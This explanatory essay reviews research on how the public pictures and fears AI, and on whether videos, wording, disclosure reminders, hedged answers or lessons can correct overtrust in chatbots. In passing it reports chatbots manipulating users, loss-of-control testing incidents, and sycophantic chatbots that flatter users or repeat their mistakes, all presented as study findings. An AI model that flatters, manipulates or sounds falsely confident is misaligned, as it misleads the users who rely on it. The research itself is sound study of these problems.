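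People can also fear deception by a machine or by someone who uses one. When Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* let voters describe their concerns in their own words, many mentioned deepfakes and disinformation. One man over 65 expected AI to "make everything visual less likely to be trustworthy". Deepfakes are usually made by people, so this is mostly a fear of what people will do with a tool. The language-model users who told Rainie and Anderson that a chatbot had manipulated them were complaining about the machine itself, which fits the picture of the computer as a conversational partner. The fear that chatbots will make people lonely also fits this picture, because it assumes that a chatbot could take the place of a friend.

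Few polls ask people both what they think AI is and what they fear from it. Matching the fears in national polls to a picture of AI therefore depends largely on how the questions were worded, and only experiments like the one about Corion test the connection directly.

### Which fears are out of proportion?

A fear is misplaced when it is much larger or smaller than the danger, so judging a fear requires measuring the danger. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for one early fear in 1961, when it counted the employees who had lost their jobs to a new computer and found very few. Nobody can yet count the job losses of the next ten years, so the 79% who expect fewer jobs may turn out to be right.

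When Pew surveyed AI experts and the public in 2024, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (The Next Web, 2026). The gap doesn't prove the public was too pessimistic. Experts know more about the technology, but many of them also earn their living from it, and they have no special knowledge of how employers or governments will behave. Leaders of several AI companies have since called for a slowdown.

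Human extinction is even harder to judge, because it has never happened and specialists disagree widely about how likely it is. For loss of control, there is at least a count, since California's complaint against OpenAI reports more than 80 testing incidents. Those incidents show that the fear has some basis, but we can't tell how large the danger is without knowing how many tests were run and how serious the incidents were.

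Researchers have measured some of the smaller risks. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's hidden arguments barely changed people's opinions, while one openly persuasive conversation changed them a good deal. Someone could therefore have overestimated the danger from that chatbot by fearing that her everyday assistant was secretly changing her politics, or underestimated it by feeling safe because she knew a chatbot was trying to persuade her. The result might differ on another subject or with a more forceful chatbot. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness over a week, but nobody knows what happens over several years, so the evidence on loneliness doesn't yet support a conclusion either way.

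People fear ordinary mistakes too little. Steyvers and colleagues found that users tend to overestimate how often language models are right. In any given week, a user is far more likely to get a confident false answer than to face something as dramatic as a machine rebellion or a mass layoff.

In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) supplied the missing comparison by asking Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 14% wanted only a human and 81% wanted both. The 14% were choosing the less accurate reader, which is a mistake if accuracy is all they care about. The 81% may have chosen well, because a doctor might catch some errors that the program misses.

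## Can people's pictures of AI be corrected?

If people trust a chatbot too much because they misunderstand it, one can tell them what it is or redesign it to give a less misleading impression. Researchers have tested both approaches. So far, short messages about AI have been better at increasing how much of a mind people see in a machine than at reducing it.

### Three videos about one technology

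In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues showed American adults without specialist knowledge one of three short videos about language models, or no video (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). The videos had the same narrator and the same account of how models learn from data, but each took a different one of Dennett's stances. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word of "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The tool video listed uses and gave tips on wording a request. The companion video said that talking to a language model was like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and called the models "social and intelligent beings".

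The 470 participants then rated how far language models possessed 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7.

| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Feeling, including free will and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the ratings for thinking and feeling by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing conclusions of their own. But even people who had just heard that the machine truly cared rated its capacity to feel near the bottom of the scale.

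The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings below those of people who saw no video. The ratings for feeling were already low, but the ratings for thinking could have fallen much further. Apparently an explanation of next-word prediction doesn't persuade people that a model thinks any less. They may not be mistaken, since a program that predicts words can still solve problems.

People who saw the tool video trusted the models' outputs more (4.77 out of 7) than people who saw the companion video (4.31). This is the result we would expect from the machine heuristic, and it suggests that telling people a chatbot is only a tool may not reduce overtrust.

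The difference in trust did not carry over to behaviour. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the videos to a new sample and had all 604 participants answer eight hard questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contradictory answer stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving was completely banned in the area. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen.

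The machine video made people warier of self-contradictory answers. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% for the whole sample. Half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so the lower agreement shows that viewers were paying attention but doesn't show that they got more questions right.

Among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers credited language models with less thinking than those who hadn't. Using Theta may have taught them something that the videos did not, but this result was exploratory and did not appear when all the groups were combined.

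### The same facts with different verbs

Many critics of AI journalism object to verbs like "thinks" and "decides", arguing that they give readers a false idea of the machine. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans with no background in computing. Each read seven or eight pages of real articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles warning of catastrophe.

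Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The table shows how their average answers changed on three subjects, in points on a five-point scale.

| Articles | AI is good for society | Testing can make AI safe | Humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
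| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Warnings about AI | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The two wordings produced similar changes, but a conventional significance test cannot show that an effect is absent. It can only fail to find one, which also happens when a study is too small. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

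Bayes factor for no effect = probability of the results if wording makes no difference / probability of the results if it makes a difference

To calculate the second probability, the researchers assumed that the likely sizes of the difference followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. They took a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong.

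For AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was 8.2, meaning the results were about eight times as likely if wording made no difference as if it did. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the chance of no effect is now about 89%. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the results for 12 of their 13 measures favoured no effect, including those for responsibility, control and safety testing. The Bayes factors for those 12 ranged from 3.8 to 9.2, so none counted as strong evidence.

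The factors also depend on the assumed size of the difference. For developers' responsibility in the language-model articles, halving that size reduced the factor from 4.9 to an inconclusive 2.6. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a moderate effect than against a slight one, and a slight effect could still add up over years of headlines.

The warnings clearly changed views on AI's effect on society, where the evidence for a change was overwhelming (a factor of about 147,000), and on safety testing, where it was strong (37). The results for control are harder to interpret. Agreement that humans might lose control fell in every group, even among people who had just read the warnings of catastrophe, probably because the second survey asked about more extreme possibilities, such as machines that nobody can switch off. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only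 with their own earlier ones, and found the result inconclusive. But agreement fell least in this group, which suggests that the warnings made people more worried about control than the other articles did.

### Why did the videos work when the wording didn't?

The best-supported explanation for the different results is that the companion video made claims that the other videos did not, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed the verbs. Their own experiment supports this, because articles that made alarming claims shifted opinion while articles with human-like verbs did not. Petersen and Almor's story about Dr. A.I. also fits, since describing the program as something that "knew" its users barely changed the average blame it received.

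The video format can't be the whole explanation, though video may be more persuasive than print. The warnings changed people's views in print, and the machine video did not change how much of a mind people thought AI had. The pictures may still have helped. The companion video drew the model as a robot, while the other two drew it as a box labelled "LLM", so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the narrator's words.

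The two teams also asked about different things. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether AI thinks or feels. A reader could credit a chatbot with a little more thought because of an article's verbs and still hold its developer responsible when it gives a restaurant customer the wrong advice about allergies. Their closest measure was a writing task in which participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. People who had read articles describing language models in human-like terms used no more human-like phrases than people who had read plain articles (a factor of 18 in favor of no difference). This is some evidence against an unmeasured effect on beliefs, although the way people describe a chatbot isn't a reliable guide to what they believe about it.

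Presenting the companion video's claims in print and asking readers both sets of questions would help to separate these explanations. Until someone runs that experiment, a campaign to correct people's ideas about AI would probably do better to dispute the claim that a chatbot cares about its users than to discourage journalists from writing that it "thinks".

### Reminding users that it isn't human

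A chatbot can also correct its users directly by telling them it is a machine. This matters most when they might otherwise think they are talking to a person. People rate a sympathetic reply as less empathetic when they learn that an AI wrote it. Laws in New York and California require chatbots to repeat the reminder at intervals. Lawmakers hope the reminders will keep users from becoming emotionally dependent.

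Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, doubt that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot will help. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in February 2026. They point to several studies in which people knew their chatbot companions were not human and became strongly attached anyway. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this state "dual consciousness" and quotes a user of the companion app Replika who knew the companion was an app but said "she does genuinely make me happy".

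Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could do harm. A lonely person may feel lonelier on hearing that her one source of support isn't human, and in the worst case a suicidal user might want to join the chatbot in its own world. They mention a young person who expressed that wish in a last message before suicide. They add that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and that confiding makes people feel closer, so reminders could even strengthen attachment. This last argument is weaker, because telling users something they already know shouldn't make them much more willing to confide.

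Other researchers think reminders could help. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) recommends them within the chat, partly because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. Both sides may be right about different people. A reminder gives new information to a confused user, but not to someone who chose a companion because it was a machine. A law that requires the same message for everyone can't allow for that difference.

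Nobody seems to have published a trial of the reminders that these laws require, so their effects on belief, dependence and distress are unknown. The size of the problem is also uncertain. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that the evidence does not show that bonds with chatbots amount to true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

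### Saying when an answer is uncertain

Expressions of uncertainty have a much clearer effect on what people do. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave people answers from an imaginary system called Marvin and let them rely on each answer or look it up. About 90% of users looked the answer up when Marvin sounded unsure, and nearly 90% relied on the answer when Marvin sounded certain. They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" almost as often, so people seem to treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one.

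Hedges help only if they come with the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and hedges on 30. If those 30 include all 20 errors, a user who checks every hedged answer will catch them all. If the chatbot hedges at random, she will still check 30 answers, but on average catch only 6 errors and accept the other 14.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, when an AI system called Marvin hedged appropriately, users soon learned to use its hedges almost perfectly. When Marvin was overconfident, users relied on 81% of its confident answers, of which only 66% were correct. They still performed worse for several rounds after its wording began to match its accuracy. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made users less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on how the system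 expressed its doubt. The paper also reports that explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while links to sources helped people tell them apart.

A general warning lacks this advantage because it is the same beside every answer. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work. But the evidence is mixed. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which explicit reminders to verify an AI's information made people less likely either to accept bad advice or to reject good advice.

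A chatbot can also express uncertainty kindly, so users lose little warmth when it does. The main drawback is the time they spend checking its answers.

### Making chatbots less warm

Developers could instead remove the features that make a chatbot seem like a person, such as its friendly tone and talk of its own feelings. This would probably change people's beliefs about the chatbot only slightly, as it did with the financial adviser that Reani and colleagues built, and might not change their trust at all.

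A colder manner may not make a chatbot more accurate. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold were about as accurate as the originals. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels, a flattering verdict was just as convincing when it was written in a mechanical style. Developers who want to reduce the harm from flattery would therefore do better to change the chatbot's verdicts than its tone.

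Removing warmth could also leave some people worse off. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot about something stressful. Their stress fell most when the chatbot both acknowledged their feelings and disclosed something about itself, so a chatbot barred from pretending to have an inner life might comfort people less. The change itself can also distress users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some grieved when an update changed a companion's personality.

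But people may overestimate how much a warm chatbot helps them. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days while the others lived as usual. The chatbot users found the conversations pleasant, but by the end they reported more loneliness and less satisfaction with life than the others, and they ate alone more often. The control group did not spend the month talking about personal troubles with anyone, so dwelling on those troubles may have caused some of the harm. The experiment also didn't compare warm chatbots with cold ones.

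A smaller trial found neither harm nor benefit overall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. De Freitas, however, found that companions relieved loneliness over a week. Together, these results don't justify removing warmth from every chatbot or promoting it as a treatment.

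### What would a better folk theory contain?

Kempton's feedback theory of the thermostat was simplified, but close enough to the truth to lead people to the right setting. A good folk theory of the chatbot would likewise be short and lead people to the right action in situations where the present pictures mislead them.

A more accurate picture might be that a chatbot composes its answers from patterns it learned from human writing, and that a company then trained it to give answers people like. A user who believed this would expect fluent, kind answers whether or not they were right, so she would not treat fluency or kindness as evidence of accuracy. She would expect the chatbot to tend to agree with whatever she seemed to think, so she might describe a quarrel without saying which side she was on. She would also remember that a company had made the chatbot and might be storing what she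 typed.

She would also need to learn from the theory when to trust the chatbot, or she would only trust it less. A general description isn't enough for this, because reliability varies between tasks and models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a score of 85% on a standard test means little to an ordinary user, and suggests giving people simple reports of how a model is likely to perform.

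Researchers have proposed other pictures. Brogan's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots* describes a 2023 paper in Nature in which Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that changing how we think and talk about language models would help us cope with them. They suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. People could then still say it "wants" to help, as they might say of a character in a play. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of telling people what values an AI might have. Writers who were told this relied on the AI less, perhaps because people who think an adviser has its own leanings look for them in its suggestions.

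### Teaching it

In several experiments, researchers have taught people parts of a theory of this kind, but nobody seems to have taught a complete one and then measured what people did with it. Puppart and Aru gave 19 Estonian students in their last year of school a short text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it well. Another 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then received ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematical puzzles, and half of the solutions were wrong.

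| What students read | Accepted correct solutions | Accepted wrong solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 63% | 49% | 14 points |
| General introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |

The students who read the full text accepted fewer solutions, both correct and wrong, and only the fall in correct ones was statistically significant. The lesson did not make them better at telling the two apart, though with 36 students, the figures could easily change in a larger study. The experiment also shows why suspicion alone is of limited use. Across both groups, students rejected a wrong solution 69 times, but went on to find the right answer in only 22 of those cases.

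A longer lesson that included practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. For three of the problems, the researchers suggested a question that left out important information and was likely to produce a poor answer.

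Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of these poor questions, compared with 67% among pupils who hadn't. When they did accept one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They accepted the good questions about as often as the others, so they had not just become more suspicious. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

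The 116 pupils were not randomly assigned. Whole classes attended according to the school timetable, so the classes may have differed to begin with. The workshop also combined explanation with practice. Puppart and Aru's students received explanation without practice, which suggests that practice matters more, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

Training users can't fully make up for a chatbot that agrees too readily. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained people to understand AI and write better prompts before they worked on a ranking task with a chatbot. The training made the chatbot less likely to repeat users' mistaken rankings, but their errors still got into its advice. The researchers concluded that developers would also have to change the systems.

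Knowing more about AI can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew most about AI overestimated the most. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' questionnaire answers about their views of AI and their own thinking habits did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot, so anyone who judges a course by questionnaire alone could miss the problem.

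It is also unclear how long these lessons last. Chen and colleagues tested people straight after the videos, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. Kempton's informant Bill forgot his improved theory of the furnace within seven months.
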